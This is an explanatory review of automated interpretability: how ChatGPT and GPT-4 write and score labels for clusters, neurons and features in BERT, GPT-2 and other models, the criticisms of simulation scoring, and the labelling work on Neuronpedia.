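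People found meaning in 87.1% of the clusters in their sample, nearly three times the share that the best tag set matched. Part of the gap arises because the annotators did not have to follow the strict 90% rule. One unmatched cluster contained verbs in several forms, so no single verb tag covered enough of it, though a person could easily recognize them as verbs. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of clusters matched rose from 30% to 50%, but the broader labels are less informative.

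Both clusters of decimals correctly match the tag "cardinal number", so this method gives them the same label, which doesn't show how they differ.

Matching takes little effort, however, so it is useful alongside human work. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that the annotators used. It first compares each cluster with the existing tags and displays any that match, so people don't have to work out again that a cluster consists of plural nouns. They can spend their time on what the tags miss, using the word cloud, the sentences and a Google search. But a ready-made label may discourage them from looking further. An annotator who sees "cardinal number" beside a cluster of decimals has less reason to read the sentences.

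Alam and colleagues say that six linguists annotated the BERT clusters, so presumably three of the six saw each one. Annotating BERT's other layers, let alone other models, would have taken far more people, so Dalvi and colleagues used the tags for those layers instead. They found that clusters based on spelling dominate the earliest layers, while clusters based on parts of speech and sentence structure are more prominent in the middle and later ones.

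### ChatGPT labels the same clusters

*Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) replaced the annotators with ChatGPT. The researchers gave it the words in a cluster, without the sentences they came from, and asked for "a short and concise label that best describes the following list of words". An earlier version of the prompt had produced illustrations along with the labels, so they also told ChatGPT to return only the label.

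Three people then evaluated the labels for 269 of the clusters in BERT ConceptNet. They saw each cluster's word cloud and some sample sentences, and decided by majority vote.

| Question | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT's label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If acceptable, is it precise? | 181 yes, 60 no | 0.34 |
| Which label is better? | ChatGPT's 82, equal 121, human 58, no majority 8 | 0.56 |

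90.7% of the labels were acceptable, and 75.1% of the acceptable labels on which there was a majority were precise, so about two thirds of all the labels were both acceptable and precise. The evaluators agreed much less about precision than about acceptability. This isn't surprising, because most people can see that "numerical data" is a true description of a list of decimals, but they may differ on whether it is specific enough.

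Mousi and colleagues report that ChatGPT's label equalled or beat the human label in 75.5% of cases. By the same count, the human label equalled or beat ChatGPT's in 66.5%. When evaluators had a preference, they chose ChatGPT's label 82 times and the human label 58 times, a modest lead. The test was not blind in practice, because evaluators could easily tell the labels apart. The human labels were paths like "SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", while ChatGPT wrote phrases like "Terms related to ice hockey". Evaluators may have preferred the phrases because they were easier to read.

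On the other hand, ChatGPT did about as well with less information. It saw only a list of words, while the human annotators had read the sentences and discussed their disagreements. Even matching the annotators would have been an important result, because a program can label far more clusters than people can. People had labelled 279 clusters, and Mousi and colleagues went on to label 39,000 from BERT and four similar models, a collection they call Transformers ConceptNet. The human evaluation covered only BERT's last layer, though, so the 90.7% may not hold for the rest of the collection.

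Mousi and colleagues also trained probes to recognise the members of particular clusters from a model's activations. For the cluster labelled "Spanish male names", the probe was 95% accurate on BERT and 98% on a related model, RoBERTa. This shows that the models represent these words similarly to one another and differently from other words. The accuracy doesn't support the label, because the probe never uses it and would be just as accurate if ChatGPT had called the cluster "football players".

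### Where ChatGPT went wrong

Mousi and colleagues examined the 58 clusters for which the evaluators preferred the human label. Ten of them had no ChatGPT label because a content filter had blocked the request. One of these ten contained words about crime and assault. The filter was part of the service they used in 2023, not a limit on what a language model can label, but it interfered with an important use of labelling, which is to find out whether a model has learned offensive associations. They could not get a label for a cluster of racial slurs in a model trained to detect hate speech.

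In eight cases, ChatGPT gave a topic label to words that shared a grammatical or spelling pattern. For example, it labelled a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". Across the whole sample, people gave 16.7% of the clusters a label about spelling or form, such as "hyphenated", compared with 1.1% for ChatGPT.

In some of these disagreements, both labels could be true. ChatGPT called one of the "hyphenated" clusters "Tennis Scores", and tennis scores do contain hyphens. Other labels are clearly wrong, such as "Surnames with 'Mc' prefix" for a cluster where not all the names began with "Mc".

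Mousi and colleagues fixed much of this with a prompt that asked for letter sequences the words had in common. With it, ChatGPT corrected all of its errors on the clusters that shared a spelling pattern. Another prompt asked for a shared part of speech. Both prompts allowed "NA" as an answer, so one could in principle run all the prompts on every cluster, but someone would still have to decide which of several true answers explains why the words were grouped together.

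In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered tokens from newer language models and had a labelling model classify each cluster as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. The labelling model classified 45% of the clusters in Llama 3.1 and 53% of those in Qwen3 as syntactic. We can't compare these figures directly with ChatGPT's because the clusters come from different models and a different clustering method, but they suggest that a language model will report grammatical patterns readily enough if the prompt mentions them.

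That leaves 40 of the 58 clusters, and for 11 of these, adding ten sentences to the prompt improved the label. A cluster of cricket scores went from "Numerical Data" to "Cricket Scores". ChatGPT had also labelled clusters of percentages, sums of money and baseball scores as numerical values, and it labelled all three correctly once the prompt included the sentences. A person with only a word cloud would make the same mistake. Even with the sentences, ChatGPT did not recognise a cluster of American rock bands and artists as such. Mousi and colleagues had left the sentences out because longer prompts cost more.

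Labels for computer code also depend on context. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) clustered tokens from models trained on programs. Computer science students labelled 500 clusters, and then GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labelled them. Without the surrounding code, GPT-4o called the symbol "<" an "Opening Bracket" when the symbol was restricting a data type. Sharma and colleagues then gave GPT-4o lines of code, worked examples and instructions to identify what the tokens do.

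A single expert judged 95.8% of the labels from the new prompt acceptable. The expert preferred GPT-4o's descriptions of the code's purpose to the students' in 83.2% of cases, but preferred its syntax labels in only 38.4%. Some of the other 61.6% may have been ties, because the expert could answer "same", and a label like "closing parenthesis" is hard to improve on. Because only one expert made these judgements, the evidence is weaker than it may look from the percentages. The expert also had to find at least three good tags before preferring GPT-4o's description, and the prompt had asked GPT-4o for three to five tags.

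### Skill, or a readiness to answer anything?

The most striking result in the ChatGPT study concerns clusters that had defeated the human annotators. Of 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable, ChatGPT gave accurate labels to 21, according to Mousi and colleagues. (Dalvi and colleagues had counted 36 such clusters among 279. Since the later study has 26 among 269, ten of the uninterpretable ones seem to have dropped out.)

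ChatGPT may well have recognised things that people had missed. It has read far more text than any annotator, and a list of minor politicians or towns in one region may look random to someone who doesn't know the names. Recognising a good label is also easier than thinking of one, so evaluators could reasonably accept a label that no person had come up with.

But the experiment can't rule out that evaluators would accept ChatGPT's labels even for unrelated words. The main prompt gave ChatGPT no option to decline, so it would have produced a label for any list. A broad label is less likely to be wrong, and an evaluator who reads the label first may notice the words that fit it and overlook the others. Mousi and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be to mix words from different clusters at random, ask ChatGPT to label the mixed lists and see how many of those labels the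 evaluators accept. The 21 labels would be impressive if evaluators accepted only 5% of the labels for mixed lists, but would mean little if they accepted 60%.

Letting the labeller decline to name a cluster would also help. In the study of code models, 21 clusters were labelled "Unclear Behavioral Role". We have more reason to take a labeller's other answers seriously if it sometimes declines, though this doesn't prove that they are right.

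### A blind test with wrong answers included

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing control. The team needed a large list of concepts to train a model at Guide Labs. A language model wrote short tags for millions of passages of text, and a clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups. The team removed about 17,000 incoherent groups, then a language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. These groups come from tags on text rather than from a model's activations, but naming them is much the same task.

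Madsen and colleagues worried that a language model can write a fluent label for a group whose members have nothing in common, which was the problem with the 21 clusters. They also thought it wasn't enough to ask people whether a label seemed reasonable, because people may agree without checking whether they would have chosen it themselves. So they had people write labels first and judge them later.

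The evidence was a list of words for each concept, ranked by "lift":

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

The lift of a word w for a concept c is how often w appears in passages about c, divided by how often it appears in all passages. Suppose "people" makes up 0.3% of the words in passages about sailing and 0.2% of words overall, while "rudder" makes up 0.1% and 0.001%. A word cloud would print "people" three times as large as "rudder". But the lift of "people" is only 1.5 and that of "rudder" is 100, so "rudder" would rank far higher on the list. Because the words come from whole passages, the list also keeps some of the context that a word cloud loses. For example, lists for percentages and for sums of money would probably contain different words, even if the numbers were the same.

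In the first phase, nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts, without labels. They wrote a name for each and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2. A rating of 1 or 2 meant the person saw little or nothing to name, although the language model had named all 100 concepts.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different labels fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. These included the language model's label, labels that other people had written in the first phase, and two deliberately wrong ones. One wrong label came from a similarly named concept, and the other from a nearby branch of a library classification. The raters did not know where any label came from, and nobody rated their own. When there was no second human label, the researchers used a vague filler instead.

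| Source of the name | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Person | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in the classification | 2.08 |
| Vague filler | 1.62 |

The raters clearly did not accept just any plausible name. They gave the language model's labels a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for the human labels. This is better evidence than the ChatGPT study provided, because the test was blind, both kinds of label were short phrases and the wrong names showed what a bad score looks like. However, names for a similar but wrong concept scored 2.72, which means raters thought they fitted moderately well. Some wrong labels would therefore probably pass a test that asks only whether a label is acceptable.

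Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the language model's lead over people depended on how coherent the concepts were. The lead was about 0.5 points for concepts that the first group had found moderately or highly coherent, but only 0.22 for the least coherent. They argue that the lead should not have varied much with coherence if the model had been producing attractive names regardless of the evidence. That is reasonable, but the model still had a lead on the incoherent lists, where the best answer may have been that there was no concept.

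The study doesn't show whether people or the language model are better at labelling, because they worked from different evidence. People saw the word lists, while the language model saw 50 to 100 of the tags in each group, and a tag such as "missing dog" is already close to a label. People had an advantage too, since the raters judged every name against the same lists that the human labellers had used. The sample is also small, and some of the concepts were technical enough that a specialist might have named or rated them differently. A language model had already filtered out the incoherent groups, so the test included few of the cases in which a willingness to label any group would do the most harm.

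## OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons: labels written and scored by GPT-4

People had to judge ChatGPT's labels for the BERT clusters, because a bare list of words gives a program little to check a label against. A program can check a neuron's label against the neuron's activations. If "dogs" is the right label, the neuron should fire on "dog" in texts that the labeller has never seen, and not on "bank". Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this check in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write a label for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model, and then grade the labels by using them to predict the neurons' activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, trace today's dominant ways of scoring labels back to this work.

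### Explain, simulate, score

For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large set of text excerpts, find the five in which the neuron reaches its highest activations, and show them to GPT-4 with a value beside each token. GPT-4, as the explainer, writes a short label.
2. Give the label and some new excerpts to a second GPT-4 call, the simulator. It gets no activations, and predicts a value for every token from the label alone.
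3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the simulation score.

For the first step, according to Zhang and Wang, the team set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest to run from 0 to 10 and rounded them to whole numbers. Many neurons are inactive on most tokens, so a full list would be mostly zeros. If a neuron fired on fewer than 20% of the tokens, GPT-4 got a list of only the tokens with nonzero values.

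Accounts differ on how much text went into this step. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who worked from OpenAI's published code, report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens (about 3.8 million tokens) were searched and the top five shown to GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. Zhang and Wang also give five, as does *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), so five is very probably the number GPT-4 was shown. Perhaps OpenAI saved the top 20 excerpts per neuron and kept some of them for scoring, which would explain the figure of 20.

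The score is an ordinary Pearson correlation. If a₁, a₂, … are the true activations on the tokens, p₁, p₂, … are the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In an invented example, a neuron labeled "dogs" has true and predicted activations that both average 2 over a text of five tokens.

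| Token | True | Predicted | True minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| lazy | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| dog | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| cats | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The products add up to 60. The squares of the fourth column add up to 48 and those of the fifth to 80, so the score is 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97.

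The label omits cats, although the neuron also fires on them, and this lowers the score by only 0.03. A simulator that predicted activation only on "cats" would score 0. So the score depends mostly on the strongest activations. The scale of the predictions does not affect it, so a prediction of 5 for "dog" would also give 0.97.

Correlation has held up well as a formula. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of label quality with two sanity checks, and correlation was one of only five that passed both. Researchers still use it. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) computes it with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator and the same 0-to-10 scale. Most problems with the simulation score come from the texts people use to compute it.

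### Which texts to test on

Random excerpts show how a neuron behaves on ordinary text, but they often can't be used to score a label if the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that it fires on none of the 320 tokens in five random excerpts. The true activations are then all zero, and the correlation is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

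The team therefore also calculated a "top-and-random" score from five top excerpts and five random ones, which gives every neuron some activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht also note that a polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short label at all, so a low score on random text could be due to the neuron rather than the labelling method. Including the top excerpts gives some idea of how well the method would work if somebody solved that problem.

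However, half of the test consists of texts much like the ones the label came from. OpenAI therefore takes a score of at least 0.8 to mean only that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is much less than all of its behavior.

### Most labels scored badly

OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with labels scoring 0.8 or more. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, and Lee and colleagues report scores from 0.83 to 0.98 for the best 1,000 neurons, which also suggests a total above 1,000. Both counts are well under 1% of the neurons. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, give the average score as 0.15. The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variation that the predictions can account for, which is 64% at a score of 0.8 and about 2% at 0.15.

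Most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are in the first few of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Scores fall in later layers and fall sharply when the model being studied is larger. OpenAI suggested the two declines may be connected, because later layers may be harder to label. The decline in larger models was a setback for the project's broader aim of inspecting the company's biggest models for safety problems.

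A low score could result from a problem with the explainer, the simulator or the neuron. GPT-4's labels scored lower than labels written by people, and more capable explainers scored higher on average, so GPT-4's labelling explains some of the low scores. Larger simulators also did better, but none reached human performance. However, people's labels scored low too, as Pichat and colleagues note, and putting more excerpts in the prompt did not help much. Adding weaker activations made the scores worse. Many of these neurons seem to have no good short label, though a better labeller might find some that GPT-4 and the human labellers missed.

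To check whether the labels captured anything beyond single words, the team compared them with a look-up table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average wherever the token occurs. They also had GPT-4 write labels from the top entries in the table. The table can do well on a neuron for "dog", but it predicts the same value for "together" in every sentence, so it can't capture a GPT-2 XL neuron that fires on "together" only after "get", or another that fires on "had" only when the sentence is about how things might have gone differently. Bills and colleagues used this comparison to find many of their less trivial neurons. OpenAI concedes that most of the well-labelled neurons are not very interesting.

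The published data also contains a small error. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team announced in August 2023 that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. For GPT-2 Small, a smaller model that the team labelled later, the median activation was off by 0.009, and one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. The team said the model behaved very similarly in both versions, so the error probably changed few labels.

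### Raising the score

To improve a label, the team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to it. For the label "dogs", one might be a sentence about cats, which the top excerpts might never have included. The team ran the counterexamples through GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the activations. The revised labels scored higher.

Lee and colleagues instead changed the prompt, trying four formats simpler than OpenAI's. OpenAI's format puts one token and its activation value on each line, which takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to read. "Summary" shows the excerpt as normal text, followed by a list of the tokens with activations in the top 10%. "Highlight" instead puts square brackets around those tokens in the text. The other two formats combine these ideas, and one of them also includes activation values.

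| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 labels | Score, GPT-4 labels | Human rating, GPT-3.5 labels | Human rating, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |

The scores are for random neurons. The ratings, from 1 to 5, are for neurons whose published labels had scored above 0.35. Five of the paper's authors gave the ratings without knowing which prompt had produced which label. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the Summary prompt was clearly better on both measures. With GPT-4 the differences were too small to mean much, and the Summary prompt's main advantage was lower cost, because it was 59% shorter. This suggests that the column of numbers had hindered GPT-3.5 but that GPT-4 could process it well enough.

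People rated GPT-4's labels about 4.4 out of 5, but the average simulation score was about 0.23 on neurons chosen in the same way. The human rating is a much easier test, because a person only has to look at a neuron's activations and find the label reasonable, while the simulator has to predict the neuron's activation on every token.

The 0.23 is surprisingly low, because every neuron in the group had originally scored above 0.35. Lee and colleagues used a weaker simulator, since OpenAI's interface did not provide the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4, and the published labels had been revised. Selecting neurons for high scores also picks some that did well by chance on their test excerpts, and these tend to score lower on new ones. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same neurons.

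Grading GPT-3.5's labels also cost far more than generating them. For 1,000 neurons and all five prompts, Lee and colleagues paid about $2.50 for the labels and $80 to simulate and score them. GPT-4's labels cost $200. Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later replaced it with detection and fuzzing, two cheaper tests that require only yes-or-no judgements.

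The team also tried to raise the score by labeling weighted sums of neurons instead of single neurons. If most neurons are polysemantic, some weighted sum might be easier to label than any one neuron. They started with a random weighted sum, or direction, in one layer and put it through the usual three steps. They then kept the simulator's predictions fixed and adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations correlated better with those predictions. The score is a smooth function of the weights, so they could use calculus to find which way to adjust each one. GPT-4 then wrote a new label for the adjusted direction, and the team repeated the process.

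In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. The high score is less impressive because the search aimed for it, and the procedure doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions. Still, the result strongly suggests that the layer contains things with good short labels and that single neurons are mostly the wrong place to look for them. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find such directions without using labels, and later in 2023 Bricken and colleagues graded their autoencoder's features with the same kind of score.

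### Ablation scoring

A correlation treats every error in the activations alike, whether or not it makes any difference to what the model does next. The team had another measure, ablation scoring, that takes this into account. It replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

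m(x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token in the text x. In the top line, neuron n is set to the simulated values s(x). In the bottom line, it is set everywhere to its average activation μ, the prediction one would make without a label. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the positions in the text. E is the average over texts. If using the average activation shifts the output by 0.010 and using the simulated values shifts it by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions that do no better than μ score 0.

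The team regarded ablation scoring as the better standard but mostly used correlation, because ablation takes a lot of compute: the model has to process every text again with the altered values. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* points out that ablation scoring also requires the simulated values to have the right scale, which correlation ignores. When the team compared the two measures, they found correlation to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked whether GPT-4 might write labels that helped the simulator but meant nothing to people. Human judges preferred the labels with higher scores, which is some evidence against this.

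Even a perfect ablation score would not show what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might help later layers predict a capital letter or count sentences. In either case, the label "full stops" predicts the activations perfectly, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original and the label scores 1.

### Huang and colleagues test the best labels

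Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which should have been the most reliable. Their first test applies the strict reading described earlier, under which a neuron must fire on all and only the strings its label describes. To test whether each neuron fires on all such strings, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one into a sentence. To test whether it fires only on such strings, they searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

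On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that its label described (sensitivity), and the label covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired (specificity). GPT-4's labels got a combined score of 0.56, compared with 0 for labels assigned to neurons at random, so they do contain information about the neurons, but they are often wrong. Labels about spelling and other aspects of form had a higher sensitivity of 78%.

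Any activation above zero counts as firing, so a neuron that responds strongly to what its label describes and weakly to other things scores poorly on specificity. Someone who cares only about strong activations can therefore discount part of the 50%, but less easily the 36% of cases in which the label described the string and the neuron did not fire at all.

A label can score above 0.8 and still do badly because the test may not include the cases it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but this can lower the simulation score only if "2001" appears in the test. The five top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The rest of the time, the label gets a perfect score. Huang and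 colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately writing sentences about 2001.

The same weakness favours broad labels in general. Zhang and Wang describe a criticism, made in later OpenAI work, that "stop" scores well as a label for a unit that fires only on "don't stop" or "can't stop", because few of the test excerpts contain "stop" in other contexts. Bills and colleagues had already found a "don't stop" neuron and noticed that the labels were too broad. The score also doesn't penalise long labels, so GPT-4 can do well by listing several unrelated triggers for a polysemantic neuron. A high score is therefore not evidence that a neuron represents a single concept.

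Among labels with simulation scores above 0.8, a higher score did not indicate a better label. The correlation between the simulation score and the combined score in the new test was −0.1.

The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and it tends to miss days without an "on" before them. It therefore seems to respond to a phrase pattern in which days are common. Another neuron is labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it responds about equally to "major", "drastic" and "enormous". A labeller who had seen one sentence about a drastic change could have avoided this mistake. When the researchers read through 100 labels with errors of this kind, at least six involved opposites. In most cases, though, the neuron fired on things with no clear connection to the label, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

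Their second test checks whether the model uses the neuron to represent the concept in its calculation. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If one neuron represents the year, replacing its value in this sentence with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tasks like this for numbers, verbs, places and other concepts that together cover 27% of the labels, and they swapped the values of whole groups of neurons as well as single ones.

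To choose a group, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer no more often than swapping the same number of random neurons, though labels about numbers did better than random choice. Choosing neurons whose measured activations were high on tokens for the concept and low on others worked far better than choosing by label or at random.

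This last comparison puts the labels at a slight disadvantage because it selects neurons using the test inputs. But it shows that groups of neurons with the right effects exist and that selecting neurons by label missed them. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. The effects came from hundreds of neurons at once, so even a perfect label for one neuron might have failed here. On most of these tasks, using the labels to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

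### Is ordinary language precise enough?

Huang and colleagues also doubt that natural language is the right medium for labels. GPT-4's label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", for example, leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items might be all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Two people could clear this up by discussing what they meant, which a reader can't do with the 307,200 labels in the database.

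The vagueness also affects the score. When GPT-4 simulates a neuron from the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it has to interpret the phrase. The score applies only to that interpretation, so a person who reads the label differently is relying on an untested description.

Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a programming language instead, since a program either matches a string or does not. That would suit a neuron for words that begin with "an", but a short program for sentences about how things might have been seems hard to write. Labelling projects have mostly kept to ordinary language and tried to tighten the wording. In May 2025, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for the insides of many models, changed its version of OpenAI's prompt to ask for more concise labels without filler such as "phrases related to". The shorter labels are easier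 to scan but can still be ambiguous, as "pizza" leaves it unclear whether the ingredients are included.

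## Neuronpedia: from crowdsourced labels to machine labels

People wrote better labels than GPT-4 in OpenAI's study, but nobody could pay experts to label hundreds of thousands of neurons. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, tried asking the public to label them. Lin built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code, and soon turned it into a game. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls hoping to collect enough good labels to train a model that could label neurons accurately.

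### The game

Each puzzle was one neuron, at first from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Players saw the texts that activated it most and any labels that GPT-4 or other players had written. They could vote for an existing label or write their own. An advanced mode let them type a sentence and see whether the neuron fired. Later versions had pixel art, leaderboards, a hat shop, and a "Dig Mode" in which players checked whether existing labels were accurate.

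Early testers worried that seeing other people's labels first would bias them. Lin showed the labels because near-duplicates could split the vote. If some players voted for "banana" and others for "bananas", a worse label such as "cherry" might win.

A language model scored each new label using OpenAI's method. According to *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin's funding request on Manifund, the test used the top known activating text. OpenAI's top-and-random score also uses random text, which gives an overly broad label at least some chance of scoring poorly. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin paid personally, so players could at first submit only three new labels a day.

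Lin counts over 10,000 labels from players, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but doesn't say how many players there were. An earlier update on Manifund mentions about 20,000 labels and 10,000 verifications. The 20,000 may include labels written by GPT-4.

Beating GPT-4 half the time is only weak evidence that players wrote better labels, because they would also win about half the time if the two kinds of label were equally good and the scores merely noisy. Players could vote for GPT-4's label when it looked right, so they had most reason to write a new one when it looked wrong. They could also try again. In the comments Neuronpedia has kept, one player apologises for "spamming answers" while testing which phrasing would score better. Another replaced a slightly better label with a worse one because the site had not shown the first one beating GPT.

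### Players against the scorer

Many of the comments are about units that seem to have no single meaning. One player called a neuron "a polysemantic mess", and another wondered what "shalt thou" and "comes" could have in common. Players could join several meanings with "or", but these labels soon become unwieldy, and two players may list the same meanings in a different order.

Other comments are about the scores. One player on Neuronpedia wrote, "The correct answer got a very low ranking". Another complained of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and the author of one top-scoring label thought a rival's was better. The players had no answer key either, so some of these complaints may be mistaken. But the scoring did favour broad labels, such as "stop" for a unit that fires only on "don't stop". Lin also noticed that when a neuron's top texts contained "blue cat", "white cat"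 and "black cat", the label "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than the best label, "cat with a colour before it".

Players also noticed things that GPT-4 could not have learned from a few top texts. One player typed a sentence about the video game characters "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and "Deckard Cain the Elder", and the unit fired on "the" in both names, which fits another player's idea that it responds to titles containing "the" or "of". Another player suspected that an apparent sports neuron responds to words around numbers, because its weaker examples included a text about ozone levels in Los Angeles. One label described what its unit predicts rather than what it fires on: "Fires when Predictions of Tech Companies as the next token are appropriate."

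### From players to a public database

Lin closed the game in early 2024. Lin said it served only "one facet of a specific research question" and that the site could help more researchers in other ways. Lin credits the new direction to Joseph Bloom, who had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia put Bloom's features online in about 295,000 pages, each showing one feature's activations and related data.

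Another reason, according to the Manifund page, was that sparse autoencoders produce so much data that researchers without their own engineers struggle to work with it. Lin and Bloom wanted a shared database like those biologists use for genes and proteins, and they thought that labelling at this scale might require "significant automation". That seems right, since the game had collected at most about 20,000 labels in roughly half a year. At that pace, players would have needed over seven years to label Bloom's features alone. GPT-3.5 labelled them instead, using OpenAI's method.

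By March 2025, according to Lin, the site held more than 50 million labels. On one feature's page, Neuronpedia credits the label to GPT-4o mini, "Triggered by @bot", so apparently no person requested it. The site has since begun to include neurons again, and its *Introduction* lists 8.6 million of them in ten models, with labels from community researchers. It also lists a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations directly into English.

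### What each machine label is based on

Neuronpedia publishes the settings for each kind of label. Several kinds use both the texts that activate a unit and the unit's top logits, which are the tokens whose probability of coming next it raises most.

- Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is OpenAI's prompt, which gives the explainer each token with its activation.
- *np_token-act-pair-logits* adds the top logits and asks for a shorter label.
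- *np_max-act-logits* shows 24 tokens around the highest activation, the token where it occurs and the top ten logits. The explainer also gets a list of the tokens that come next in the texts.
- *np_max-act* is a simpler version that shows the top tokens and texts without the logits.
- *np_acts-logits-general* uses texts and logits but gives fewer instructions, and is meant for more capable explainers.
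- *eleuther acts top20* uses EleutherAI's format, with 20 top examples. EleutherAI marks the activating tokens inside the text instead of listing numbers.
- *oai_attention-head* is for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. One label reads: attends to the token "iPhone" from the token "Android".

Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* why the site added logits and following tokens to its labelling prompt. For one feature, the token after the highest activation was always "8". With OpenAI's prompt, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the feature "citation numbers", while the new prompt produced "say 8". Another feature's old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code, but its top logits were all cities, so the new label was "cities".

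The method's developer chose these two examples, but they show a gap in the older evidence. The label "say 8" is clearly about the output, but a reader who sees only "cities" can't tell whether the feature fires on cities or makes the model more likely to name one. Lin also warns that such short labels may miss subtle patterns spread over long texts, but had not yet found a case.

Short labels can lose information even when they are right. For one feature of Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 'words that begin with the letter sequence "Bro"' with OpenAI's prompt, but only "Bro" with *np_max-act*. Someone searching the site for slang would find the second label and probably misunderstand it. The label also depends on the explainer model. For one feature of Gemma 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech", both using *np_max-act-logits*. The example text on the page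 contains "non-consecutively" in a sentence about a study population, so both labels are understandable, but they are very different claims about the feature.

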